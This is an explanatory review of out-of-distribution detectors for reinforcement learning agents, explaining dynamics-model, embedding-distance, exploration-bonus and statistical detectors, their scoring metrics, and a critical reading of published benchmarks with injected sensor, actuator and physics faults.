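# How detectors of unfamiliar conditions compare on reinforcement learning benchmarks with injected shifts

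## The detectors compared and how the tests score them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation (joint angles for a robot, position and speed for a spacecraft), picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts a neural network, the agent's policy, until its actions earn a high total reward. Developers often then freeze the network's weights and deploy the agent, so it no longer learns.

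Conditions can change after a policy is trained. A sensor fails, a motor jams, or a robot arm has to handle a box twenty times heavier than the one it trained with. The policy still returns an action, because it returns one for any input, and the action doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) call this failing silently.

An out-of-distribution detector, which many papers call an "anomaly detector", is a separate program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when conditions stop resembling those of training. Researchers have built detectors from neural networks that predict what the environment will do next, distances measured inside a network, novelty signals first designed to make agents explore, and statistical methods decades older than deep learning. In a real deployment, it is hard to tell which detectors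 work because nobody records exactly when a fault began, such as when a bearing started to wear. Researchers therefore cause faults themselves so that they know when each one starts.

### How a test runs

The experimenters train an agent, freeze it and record episodes of it acting in the unaltered environment. They fit a detector only on these clean episodes. Then they run the same frozen agent again and, at a timestep called the onset, inject a shift by changing something, such as switching off a sensor or raising gravity. The detector gives every timestep of the new episode an anomaly score, a number that should be higher when the timestep is more unusual. Because the experimenters chose the onset, they can label the timesteps before it as clean and those from it onward as anomalous, then grade the scores against these labels.

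Keeping the shifted episodes out of fitting matters because a classifier trained on examples of dead sensors would presumably detect dead sensors very well, but its score wouldn't show how well it detects faults its builders never considered.

Published tests follow this outline but differ in when the shift starts and how much clean data the detectors get. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) starts the shift a third of the way through each episode and fits its detectors on 30 clean episodes. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) starts it at a random point and supplies 10,000 clean episodes for each environment. Haider and colleagues use 100 clean episodes and alter the environment for whole episodes, so every timestep of a shifted episode counts as anomalous. The amount of clean data may favor some detectors over others, since 30 episodes could be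 plenty for estimating a mean and a covariance but rather few for training a neural network.

Each injected shift also has a severity setting that controls its size. Danesh and Fern keep the severity low enough that the agent does not fall over or crash soon after onset. A crash is trivial to detect, and a warning is only useful if it comes before the crash.

### Three places to inject a shift

An agent and its environment form a loop, and experimenters can interfere with it at three points.

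Injected shifts can corrupt the agent's observations. In a sensor shutdown, one or more readings drop to zero and stay there. The environment behaves as before, but the agent observes it incorrectly.

Injected shifts can interfere with the actions an agent executes. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently using three engines. When Mittag and colleagues inject a stuck actuator at full severity, the craft repeats one engine command until the episode ends, whatever action the policy chooses. The detector receives the action the policy chose, while the executed action goes into a separate record that the detector never gets. The ordinary logs of a real machine might likewise include the command but not the fault.

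Researchers can also change the environment's dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. Danesh and Fern, for instance, raise gravity from 9.8 to between 10 and 11 in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides shifts into only two kinds. A sensory shift changes what the agent observes but not the environment, while a semantic shift changes the probability of the next state given the current state and action. By that definition, a stuck actuator is a semantic shift, provided "action" means the commanded action. In practice, the categories overlap. Danesh and Fern class wind as a change of dynamics, but in their simpler environments they simulate it by cancelling a percentage of the agent's moves in one direction and reinforcing moves in the other.

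Benchmarks also differ in when they corrupt the observations. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before the policy receives them, so the agent acts on bad information and its whole trajectory changes. Mittag and colleagues let the agent finish a normal episode, then edit the observations in the recording. Two benchmarks' results for "sensor noise" can therefore measure slightly different things. Mittag and colleagues inject action and dynamics faults while the episode is running, because an edited recording would contain states that did not follow from the actions.

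### Dynamics models

A dynamics model is a network trained on clean episodes to predict the next state, $s_{t+1}$, from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. In most tests, researchers train several of these models, from different starting weights or on different random samples of the data, and call the group an ensemble. Two different anomaly scores can be computed from an ensemble.

Prediction error compares the forecasts with what then happened. Danesh and Fern average the gap over all $N$ predictions that the ensemble produces, which for a forecast one step ahead gives

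$$z_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1} \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1}$ is one predicted next state and the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences across the state's coordinates.

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, keeps only the smallest gap. Haider's group introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). Each of its $M$ networks outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution over next states instead of a single guess. The detector draws $K$ samples from each distribution and scores the timestep by the best of them:

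$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 .$$

A timestep gets a high score only if every sample is far from the true outcome. That makes some sense where several outcomes are normal, as when a leg may or may not touch the ground, because one sample near the true outcome keeps the score low.

Ensemble disagreement measures how far the models' predictions lie from one another. With $\bar{s}_{t+1}$ for the average prediction of $M$ models, the score is their variance:

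$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The observed next state $s_{t+1}$ appears in both of the prediction-error formulas. It does not appear in this one.

Suppose three models predict a vehicle's next velocity as 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. In a clean run, the actual velocity is 1.01. After an injected shift, the same state and action lead to a velocity of 1.30.

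| Score | Observed 1.01 (clean) | Observed 1.30 (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute prediction error | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| Smallest squared prediction error | 0.0001 | 0.0784 |
| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |

After the shift, the average error is 18 times larger and the smallest squared error is 784 times larger, but the disagreement among the three predictions is unchanged. The predictions depend only on the current state and the action, both of which were ordinary, so their variance would be the same whether the outcome was 1.30 or 130.

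At the next timestep, however, the velocity of 1.30 is part of the input. If no clean episode contained a velocity near that value, the three models had no training data there, and their predictions may well disagree. Disagreement can thus detect a shift through its consequences, once the agent has reached unfamiliar states. It can completely miss a shift that keeps the agent among familiar states.

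Disagreement entered reinforcement learning as a reward for exploring, and its formula deliberately leaves out the next state. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) notes this and uses it to optimise the policy more efficiently. The omission is a handicap for a fault detector, because the score can't reflect whether the predictions matched the state that followed.

A large prediction error is ambiguous. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out that the transition may be anomalous, or it may just be hard to predict, perhaps because the model is too small or several outcomes are normal. They also note that an agent can end up in unfamiliar states where each single step remains perfectly predictable, so a transition model's prediction error doesn't reveal that anything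 is unusual.

### Distances in a network's embedding

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the list of numbers that an inner layer produces is an embedding of that input. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar embeddings. The embedding distance detector therefore records the embeddings of clean data and measures how far a new input's embedding is from them.

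Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the embedding from the policy network itself, at the last layer before the one that outputs actions. They run the frozen agent, sort the clean states by the action $c$ that the agent chose in each, and compute a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for every group. A new state $s$ with embedding $f(s)$ then scores

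$$M(s) = \min_{c}\,(f(s)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(s)-\mu_c).$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group. It works like ordinary squared distance, except that the inverse covariance matrix stretches directions in which clean data vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot. If each group follows a multivariate normal distribution, clean scores follow a chi-squared distribution, and the alarm threshold can be calculated from its formula. A robust variant guards against bad data in the fitting set by estimating the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of points. As written, the method needs a finite list of actions to sort by, so it applies to Atari games but not to a robot that can set its motors to any value.

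The bell-shape assumption may be wrong. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop it in their work on image classifiers. They scale every embedding to length one and score a new input $z^{*}$ by its distance to the $k$-th closest training embedding,

$$r_k(z^{*}) = \lVert z^{*} - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 ,$$

with no assumption about the shape of the cloud. With a large $k$, a few stray training points cannot make an odd input look familiar.

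The embedding need not come from the policy. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) measures Mahalanobis distance in a representation learned from the observations of a physical system, and uses the result to switch between a learned controller and another one. One reason to use a separate representation is that a policy network only has to retain what helps it choose actions, so a change that doesn't affect the choice might not show up in its last layers. That is a defect only if the detector is meant to report such changes.

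All of these distances are computed from one input at a time. Mittag and colleagues include a shift that replaces each observation with one from up to ten timesteps earlier. The distances would not detect this shift, because each delayed observation looks plausible on its own and its position in an embedding would be normal.

### Exploration bonuses

Some tasks offer so little reward that an agent acting at random may never find any. One remedy is to add an exploration bonus, a second reward that is high in states the agent has rarely visited. This bonus already measures novelty, so it can serve as an anomaly score with few changes.

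Random network distillation is the best-known candidate. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so its output for a given observation is arbitrary but always the same. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ trains to imitate that output on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus for an observation $x$ is the remaining error:

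$$z(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

A predictor network trained to imitate a random network tends to make smaller errors on inputs like those it trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. For use as a detector, the predictor trains only on clean data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this method to robots and gives both networks the policy's embedding of each observation instead of the raw observation, so its score is related to the embedding distances.

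Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can fail: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity, and training that did not find the best fit. Only the first signals novelty. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation might watch television static forever, because static is never predictable. Using a fixed, randomly initialized network as the target removes the second and third reasons, because its output for a given input never varies and the designers can choose a network that the predictor is able to match.

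However, the score does not measure how one state leads to another. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration methods, describes the bonus as independent of the agent's actions and of any learned dynamics. If gravity rises slightly and every state still looks familiar, the error should not grow.

A frozen random network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues subtract each coordinate's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between -5 and 5. A detector that keeps this clipping would treat a reading six standard deviations above the mean the same as one sixty above it.

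The division between this family and the dynamics models is partly a matter of convention. *CIG* lists forward-model prediction error and ensemble disagreement as exploration bonuses, alongside random network distillation.

### Simple statistics

A simple statistical baseline needs no neural network. Mahalanobis distance can work directly on the observed state $x_t$, with a single mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the clean data:

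$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu).$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. Because the covariance describes how readings normally vary together, the score can be high when each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual. For example, a lander may often fall fast when it is high up and often be close to the ground, but rarely do both at once.

One mean and one covariance describe an ellipse-shaped cloud, and clean data may form several clumps or a curve. Kernel density estimation copes with that by placing a small bump on each of the $n$ clean points and averaging the heights of all the bumps at the observed state. The lower the average, the higher the score:

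$$z_t = -\log\Big(\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_h(x_t - c_j)\Big),$$

where $c_j$ is the $j$-th clean point, $B_h$ is a bump of width $h$ that encloses a total volume of one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. States where few bumps overlap get high scores. The estimate deteriorates as the number of coordinates grows, and a poor choice of $h$ can spoil it.

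The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, brings in time. It tracks one quantity $e_t$ whose average on clean data is $\nu$, and adds up the excess:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

The slack $k$ makes the total fall whenever a reading is below $\nu + k$. With $\nu = 1.0$ and $k = 0.1$, a reading of 1.3 adds 0.2. That increase soon disappears if the next readings are normal, but ten readings of 1.3 in a row bring the total to 2.0. CUSUM therefore suits small shifts that persist and is weak on brief ones. Other detectors also use CUSUM as a component. Danesh and Fern use it to decide when a run of prediction errors justifies an alarm, and Nasvytis and colleagues apply it to the scores of their own detector.

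That detector, DEXTER, summarises a moving window of recent observations, which Nasvytis and colleagues set to ten timesteps. For each coordinate of the state, standard software computes many features of the window, including its minimum, its median, its number of peaks and how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores these features. Each of its many random trees repeatedly splits a sample of clean data at random values of random features. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, because little else lies near it, so a shorter average path through the trees gives a higher anomaly score. DEXTER fits one forest per coordinate and averages their scores.

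Both benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues include a simpler window detector. It computes statistics over a window of observations, such as the mean, the spread and the differences between successive observations, and measures how far they are from their values in clean data. A window can reveal a change in the pattern over time that no single observation would show, but it takes a few timesteps to fill with shifted data.

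The benchmarks also include some detectors outside these four families. The most common is the autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct clean observations. Its score is the reconstruction error.

### From scores to grades

The tests usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous timestep scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

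If three clean timesteps score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalous ones score 2.5 and 4, there are six pairs of one anomalous and one clean timestep. The score of 4 is higher than all three clean scores, and 2.5 is higher than two of them. The anomalous timestep therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the top score were 400 instead of 4. It can therefore compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, and it needs no alarm threshold.

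It does need clean timesteps, and the result depends on which ones are used. Danesh and Fern use the timesteps before onset in the same episode. Haider and colleagues use separate clean episodes. Mittag and colleagues prefer a matched-time comparison, which compares each score after onset with the score at the same timestep of a clean episode run from the same seed. This avoids crediting a detector for scores that rise over an episode anyway.

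Some studies also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of anomalous timesteps that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The curve plots precision against recall as the alarm threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of anomalous timesteps in the test, so AUPRC figures from tests with different proportions are not comparable.

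The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall is the share of clean timesteps that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. In the small example, that means catching both anomalous timesteps, so the threshold has to fall to 2.5. The clean timestep that scores 3 then raises an alarm too, and the rate is one in three. Work on image classifiers often reverses the definition. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of clean inputs pass, then count the anomalous inputs that also pass. Both versions are called FPR95, but a figure from one cannot be converted into the other.

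Detection delay is the number of timesteps between onset and the first alarm. Unlike AUROC, it requires a threshold, which experimenters set from clean data alone, and the rule they choose affects the result. If a detector never raises an alarm, they usually record the delay as the time left in the episode or the episode's full length, so an average delay can hide complete misses. A short delay also means little without the false-alarm rate. If 5 per cent of clean timesteps cross the threshold, independently of one another, a detector whose scores do not respond to the shift would still raise its first alarm about 19 timesteps after onset on average.

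## Tests of agent uncertainty and learned dynamics models, 2019 to 2025

Most of the tests published between 2019 and 2025 came from researchers who were introducing their own detector, benchmark or both. They chose the injected shifts, built or adapted the rival detectors and ran the comparison. Such a test can show that a signal exists, for example that prediction error rises when a motor weakens. It can also show that one ingredient matters, if the researchers vary only that ingredient. It is much weaker evidence about which detector is best. Inventors know their own method thoroughly and the rivals mostly from papers, so they will probably get better results from their own. They are also likely to think first of the kind of shift they designed it to detect.

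### Uncertainty in the agent's own networks

The earliest of these detectors needed no model of the environment. Many agents contain a value network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training corrects these estimates only where the agent has experience. If several value networks learn from the same experience, their estimates should be close together in familiar states and can lie far apart elsewhere. Their variance can therefore serve as an anomaly score:

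$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

The formula resembles ensemble disagreement among dynamics models, but it compares these networks' estimates of how good an action is rather than predictions of what will happen next.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the agent's uncertainty in a gridworld, a small map on which the agent moves one square at a time. Their fuller test, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added LunarLander and evaluated the resulting alarms.

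One of their methods was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but if it stays on afterwards, the same input gives a slightly different output on every pass. The group measured the variance over 40 or 80 passes and let the network learn its own dropout rate. The alternative was a bootstrap ensemble, which had ten output layers on top of shared hidden layers. Each output layer trained on a random 70 per cent of the data or, in another version, on all of it. Another variant added the output of a fixed random network to the ten outputs, which should help them keep differing on inputs that the training data doesn't cover.

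In the gridworld, a wall with two openings separates two rooms. During training, the agent started somewhere in the five leftmost columns and its goal lay in the five rightmost. Each step up in severity moved the starting range one column to the right and the goal range one column to the left. In LunarLander, the landing pad moved from the upper left towards the lower right. The alarm threshold was the mean uncertainty on training data plus one standard deviation. The group graded the alarms by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, using data from 30 episodes per setting.

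The bootstrap ensembles scored between 0.674 and 0.958 in the gridworld, and the score rose with severity. In LunarLander, the variant with the fixed random network did best, reaching 0.903 at the highest severity. Dropout ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 in the gridworld and from 0.280 to 0.484 in LunarLander, with no clear relation to severity.

The low end of the bootstrap range is less impressive when compared with a detector that raises an alarm at every timestep, which has an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1) if clean and shifted timesteps are equally common. The mildest gridworld shift also changes little. Four of its five starting columns and four of its five goal columns occurred in training, so about 64 per cent of its episodes could have been training episodes. Their timesteps all count as anomalous anyway, so no detector could score well on those labels. The ensembles reached 0.958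 at the fifth level, where neither range overlaps with training.

A better threshold would not have helped dropout much. A badly placed threshold can ruin F1 even when the underlying scores are good, but Sedlmeier and colleagues also plotted average uncertainty over training. As training progressed, the averages for the training layout and the most distant layout separated for a bootstrap ensemble but not for dropout. The ensemble's uncertainty also rose as the agent's reward fell, whereas dropout's fell sharply between the second and third gridworld shifts even though the reward fell too.

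All of these shifts moved the agent's starting point or its target. The agent's sensors and motors worked normally and the physics stayed the same, so the results don't show how value uncertainty responds to a fault.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two control tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they set gravity, masses, pole length and motor force to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, the range was a twentieth to twenty times. In Pong, a video game the agent plays from screen images, they corrupted the images with noise, motion blur or pixelation. They then tested detectors on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

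The study compared dropout, DropConnect and ensembles of separately initialised networks, with five trials per test. DropConnect works like dropout but switches off individual connections instead of whole units. The study concluded that ensembles were the best method overall and the most consistent, although dropout did better on Pendulum.

Their ranking is based on each method's best trial, and the published shifts differ between methods. In Cartpole, for example, the gravity result is for a gravity of 98 with the ensemble, 78.4 with DropConnect and 49 with dropout. Averages over five trials, for shifts that at least two methods share, allow a more cautious comparison. A dash marks a combination with no published score.

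| Shift | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length 2 | – | 0.880 ± 0.089 | 0.883 ± 0.064 |
| Pendulum, gravity 50 | 0.661 ± 0.060 | 0.586 ± 0.021 | – |
| Pendulum, pole length 5 | 0.614 ± 0.040 | 0.636 ± 0.069 | – |
| Pendulum, pole mass 5 | 0.684 ± 0.031 | 0.596 ± 0.086 | – |
| Pong, strongest Gaussian noise | – | 0.815 ± 0.012 | 0.825 ± 0.005 |
| Pong, strongest impulse noise | – | 0.814 ± 0.010 | 0.830 ± 0.004 |
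| Pong, mildest motion blur tested | – | 0.695 ± 0.011 | 0.897 ± 0.011 |
| Pong, milder pixelation | – | 0.589 ± 0.012 | 0.823 ± 0.000 |

In Cartpole, the ensemble and DropConnect are tied. The ensemble has a large lead on blurred and pixelated images, but almost none on noisy ones. With weaker Gaussian noise, DropConnect leads 0.681 to 0.635. On Pendulum, the ensemble averages only 0.602 and 0.573 on its own two published shifts.

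Reporting only the best trial also favors methods whose scores vary widely. DropConnect's five scores for a gravity of 78.4 ranged from 0.693 to 0.992, with a mean of 0.824. The ensemble was steadier than that, but its results only partly support its reputation for consistency. In Cartpole, its standard deviations of 0.045 and 0.064 are no better than dropout's 0.049, 0.069 and 0.013. The ensemble also scored exactly 0.823 in all five pixelation trials, which would be unlikely if its networks had been retrained for each trial.

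The ensemble sometimes gave a weaker warning when the corruption was stronger. Its average score fell from 0.897 to 0.834 as motion blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as pixelation became coarser. Perhaps heavy smoothing leaves so little detail in a Pong screen that the networks all return similar values.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the learning algorithm may explain some of the differences, since the Pendulum agent used a different algorithm from the other two. The design can't separate the algorithm's effect from the environment's. Together with the gridworld and LunarLander findings, their results reasonably support ensembles over dropout for agents that learn action values, but show no clear advantage for ensembles over DropConnect.

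### Prediction error on sensor and dynamics faults

A prediction of the next observation can be compared with the real one a moment later, while an estimate of total future reward is hard to check during an episode. Danesh and Fern built their 2021 benchmark around comparing predicted and real observations. It covers seven environments: Acrobot, Cartpole, LunarLander and four simulated walking or running robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D). They trained one policy per environment and recorded 1,000 shifted episodes for each pairing of an environment with one of eight faults.

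Four of the faults affect sensors, whose readings gain random noise, drop to zero, get multiplied by a constant, or drift further from the true value as the episode goes on. At most a fifth of an environment's sensors are affected at once. The other four faults are wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as a longer pole or a weaker engine.

Some of the dynamics shifts are small. In Hopper, gravity rises from 9.8 to at most 10.5, yet the average reward falls from 2,678 to 1,474. In Cartpole, gravity stays between 9 and 11, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro set it to 98. The two benchmarks' scores for changed gravity in Cartpole therefore come from very different problems.

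Danesh and Fern's detector uses a separate recurrent implicit quantile network for each sensor. "Recurrent" means that the network has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at each timestep and carries forward. Its outputs are quantiles. Given the fraction 0.3, for example, it returns a value that the sensor's next reading should fall below 30 per cent of the time. Feeding it random fractions produces a sample of plausible readings. Each network takes only past observations as input, not the agent's actions. Because the policy is frozen, those observations presumably indicate much of what the agent is about to do.

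There were three rivals. One was the same network with its samples averaged before they fed into the next step of a longer forecast. Another was an ordinary recurrent network that returns a single guess. The last was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and uses a fixed window of recent observations. Every detector was an ensemble of five models. Averaging the published AUROC values over the seven environments, for forecasts one timestep ahead, gives:

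| Predictor | Sensor faults | Dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent quantile network | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent quantile network, averaged samples | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network, single guess | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Sensor faults were easier to detect than dynamics faults in every environment. Averaged over the four predictors, the gap ranged from 0.12 in Acrobot to 0.19 in Ant. This is probably because a reading that suddenly drops to zero is far from any forecast, while slightly stronger gravity makes the forecast for each step only slightly wrong. But the dynamics faults, which were harder to detect, generally did more harm. In LunarLander, the average reward fell from 213.5 to between 124 and 186 under sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 under dynamics faults.

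The quantile network's 0.05 lead over the single-guess network also appears only for dynamics faults. Any recurrent network seems good enough to detect a dead sensor.

Gaps of that size may not be reliable evidence of a difference between methods. As Danesh and Fern describe them, the two versions of the quantile network differ only when a forecast runs more than one step ahead, so their one-step scores should be nearly equal. For sensor faults, however, those scores are 1.00 and 0.90 in LunarLander and 0.74 and 0.97 in Walker2D, so something other than the method affected them. In the other six environments, the quantile network beats the random forest on sensor faults by between 0.14 and 0.21, but in Walker2D it scores 0.74 and the random forest scores nearly 1.00. Two swapped entries in the table would explain this, though it could also be a real failure of the quantile network.

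Forecasting further ahead helped detect one fault, a drifting sensor. Its readings change so slowly that each is close to the value expected from the previous ones, and the error becomes visible only over 10 or 20 timesteps. Longer forecasts made a dead sensor harder to detect. The best horizon therefore depends on the fault, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

The memory experiment is the most informative part of the study because it changes little else. Danesh and Fern removed the memory cells from the quantile network and instead gave it a window of past observations to process all at once. In Acrobot, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 for forecasts one step ahead and from 0.84 to 0.79 for forecasts ten steps ahead. In Ant, it fell from 0.87 to 0.80 for one step and from 0.85 to 0.75 for ten. They tried other settings for the version without memory but could not close the gap. The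 test covers two of the seven environments and doesn't rule out a better network without memory.

The quantile network raised its first alarm between 2.6 and 7.3 timesteps after fault onset, depending on the environment and the type of fault. It also raised false alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of clean timesteps, which is far too high for practical use, as acknowledged in the paper. The 17 per cent rate was for sensor faults in Cartpole, where the measured delay was 5.1 timesteps. Random alarms at that rate would come about 4.9 timesteps after onset on average. The comparison is rough because a cumulative sum tends to raise alarms in clusters, but the delay alone is not evidence that the detector responded to the fault.

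All four detectors work by predicting the next observation, including the random forest, which needs no neural network. None is a simple statistical baseline, so the benchmark did not test whether a detector needs to predict observations at all.

### PEDM and its inventors' second test

Two years later, PEDM again used the agent's action in its prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* defines the conditions to detect as severe perturbations of the Markov decision process, the formal description of an environment's states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. It describes existing benchmarks as scarce and too simple, so it introduces new scenarios, and it reports that PEDM detected the perturbations better than baselines from related fields.

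PEDM then became a standard baseline. Nasvytis and colleagues compared their own detector with it in 2024, and in 2026 Mittag and colleagues still treated it as the strongest baseline that takes the agent's actions into account.

A follow-up also led by Haider gave a much closer result. The team trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 clean episodes. They then made five changes: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box twenty times heavier, a sphere in place of the box, a starting position near the edge of the table, and a box that slides at a quarter of a metre per second.

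PEDM had two rivals. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the current state to the closest state in the clean data. It uses the raw 25 numbers of the observation, with no neural network and no action. The other was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which the authors scored by its prediction error over several steps. The AUROC values were:

| Shift | Nearest neighbour | Recurrent network | PEDM |
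|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heavy box | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sphere | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Moving box | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

PEDM tied with the recurrent network on three of the five shifts and with the nearest-neighbour search on average. This weakens the case for dynamics models, because PEDM's inventors had every reason to run it well and a lookup of stored states still matched it. But PEDM had the lowest average false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, at 0.36 against 0.39 for the recurrent network and 0.43 for the nearest-neighbour search.

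The detectors' poor results in two rows are consistent with how they work. A box near the edge puts the arm in extreme positions, which a measure of distance between states picks up. But the box still moves as usual when the gripper pushes it, so PEDM's forecasts remain fairly accurate. A heavy box looks exactly like a light one until the arm tries to lift it, and then the forecasts are wrong.

Haider and colleagues then tested whether the alarms would have prevented accidents, defined as a box falling to the floor or more than ten centimetres onto the table. Accidents occurred in 198 episodes across the five shifts. They replayed each episode, switching from the policy to a fallback that holds the arm still, and moved the switch progressively earlier to find when it would prevent the accident. The fallback could prevent 151 of the 198 accidents. The average lead time it needed ranged from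 10 timesteps for boxes near the edge to 20 for moving boxes.

In this test, an alarm counted as correct only if it came while the fallback could still prevent the accident. The thresholds were set from clean data so that 99 per cent of clean timesteps passed as normal. Averaged over the shifts, PEDM raised the alarm in time for 65 per cent of all accidents, against 55 per cent for the recurrent network and 52 per cent for the nearest-neighbour search. The totals include accidents that the fallback could not have prevented. With the heavy box, the three AUROC values are almost identical, but PEDM was in time for 43 per cent of accidents and the other two detectors for 13 and 10 per cent.

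False-positive rates on this scale were between 0.81 and 0.85 for all three detectors. Many shifted episodes are harmless, and the arm delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 attempts. A detector that correctly reports the extra weight would therefore often stop a robot that would have succeeded. This limits the use of PEDM's advantage in timing when the fallback is to abandon the task. The comparison also covers only one task, one trained policy and one kind of fallback.

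### A learned transition distribution with a conformal threshold

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) wanted a single detector that could detect both changes in the environment's transition probabilities and, in an unchanged environment, states that the agent rarely met in training. They argue that uncertainty methods can miss the changed probabilities and that earlier transition models were not designed to detect the rarely met states.

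The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, each started from different random weights. "Variational" means that the network compresses its input into a probability distribution instead of a fixed code, and "conditional" means that it also receives some context. Here, the input is the new state $s_2$ and the context is the previous state $s_1$. The frozen policy determines the action from $s_1$, so the networks don't receive the action separately. A pair of states that resembles the training data should give a small reconstruction error.

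To set the alarm threshold, Prashant and colleagues use conformal prediction, a technique that compares a new score with a sorted list of earlier ones. They run the agent for $M$ clean timesteps, collect the errors of all $N$ networks and sort them from smallest to largest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(MN)}$. A new transition with errors $r_1^*, \dots, r_N^*$ raises an alarm if every error reaches the chosen position in the list:

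$$\min_i r_i^* \ge r_{(\lfloor \delta MN \rfloor)} .$$

According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches a share $1-\delta$ of anomalous transitions. But the guarantee needs the extra assumption that shifted transitions produce errors at least as large as clean ones. The list contains only clean errors, which can't show how large the errors will be after an unknown shift.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and a single network, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors. Under the assumption, at least 95 per cent of shifted transitions exceed it, but so do 95 per cent of clean ones. With five networks, an alarm requires all five errors to exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, about 77 per cent of clean transitions would still trigger it ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), and the assumption would guarantee no more than the same rate for shifted transitions. A detector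 whose scores contained no information about the shift would meet the same bound.

Conformal prediction more commonly puts the threshold near the top of the list of calibration scores. This limits false alarms if clean deployment data resemble the calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee how many shifts the detector catches. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. They added more networks to reduce that rate and leave further reductions to future work. Their guarantee doesn't support their AUROC results, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

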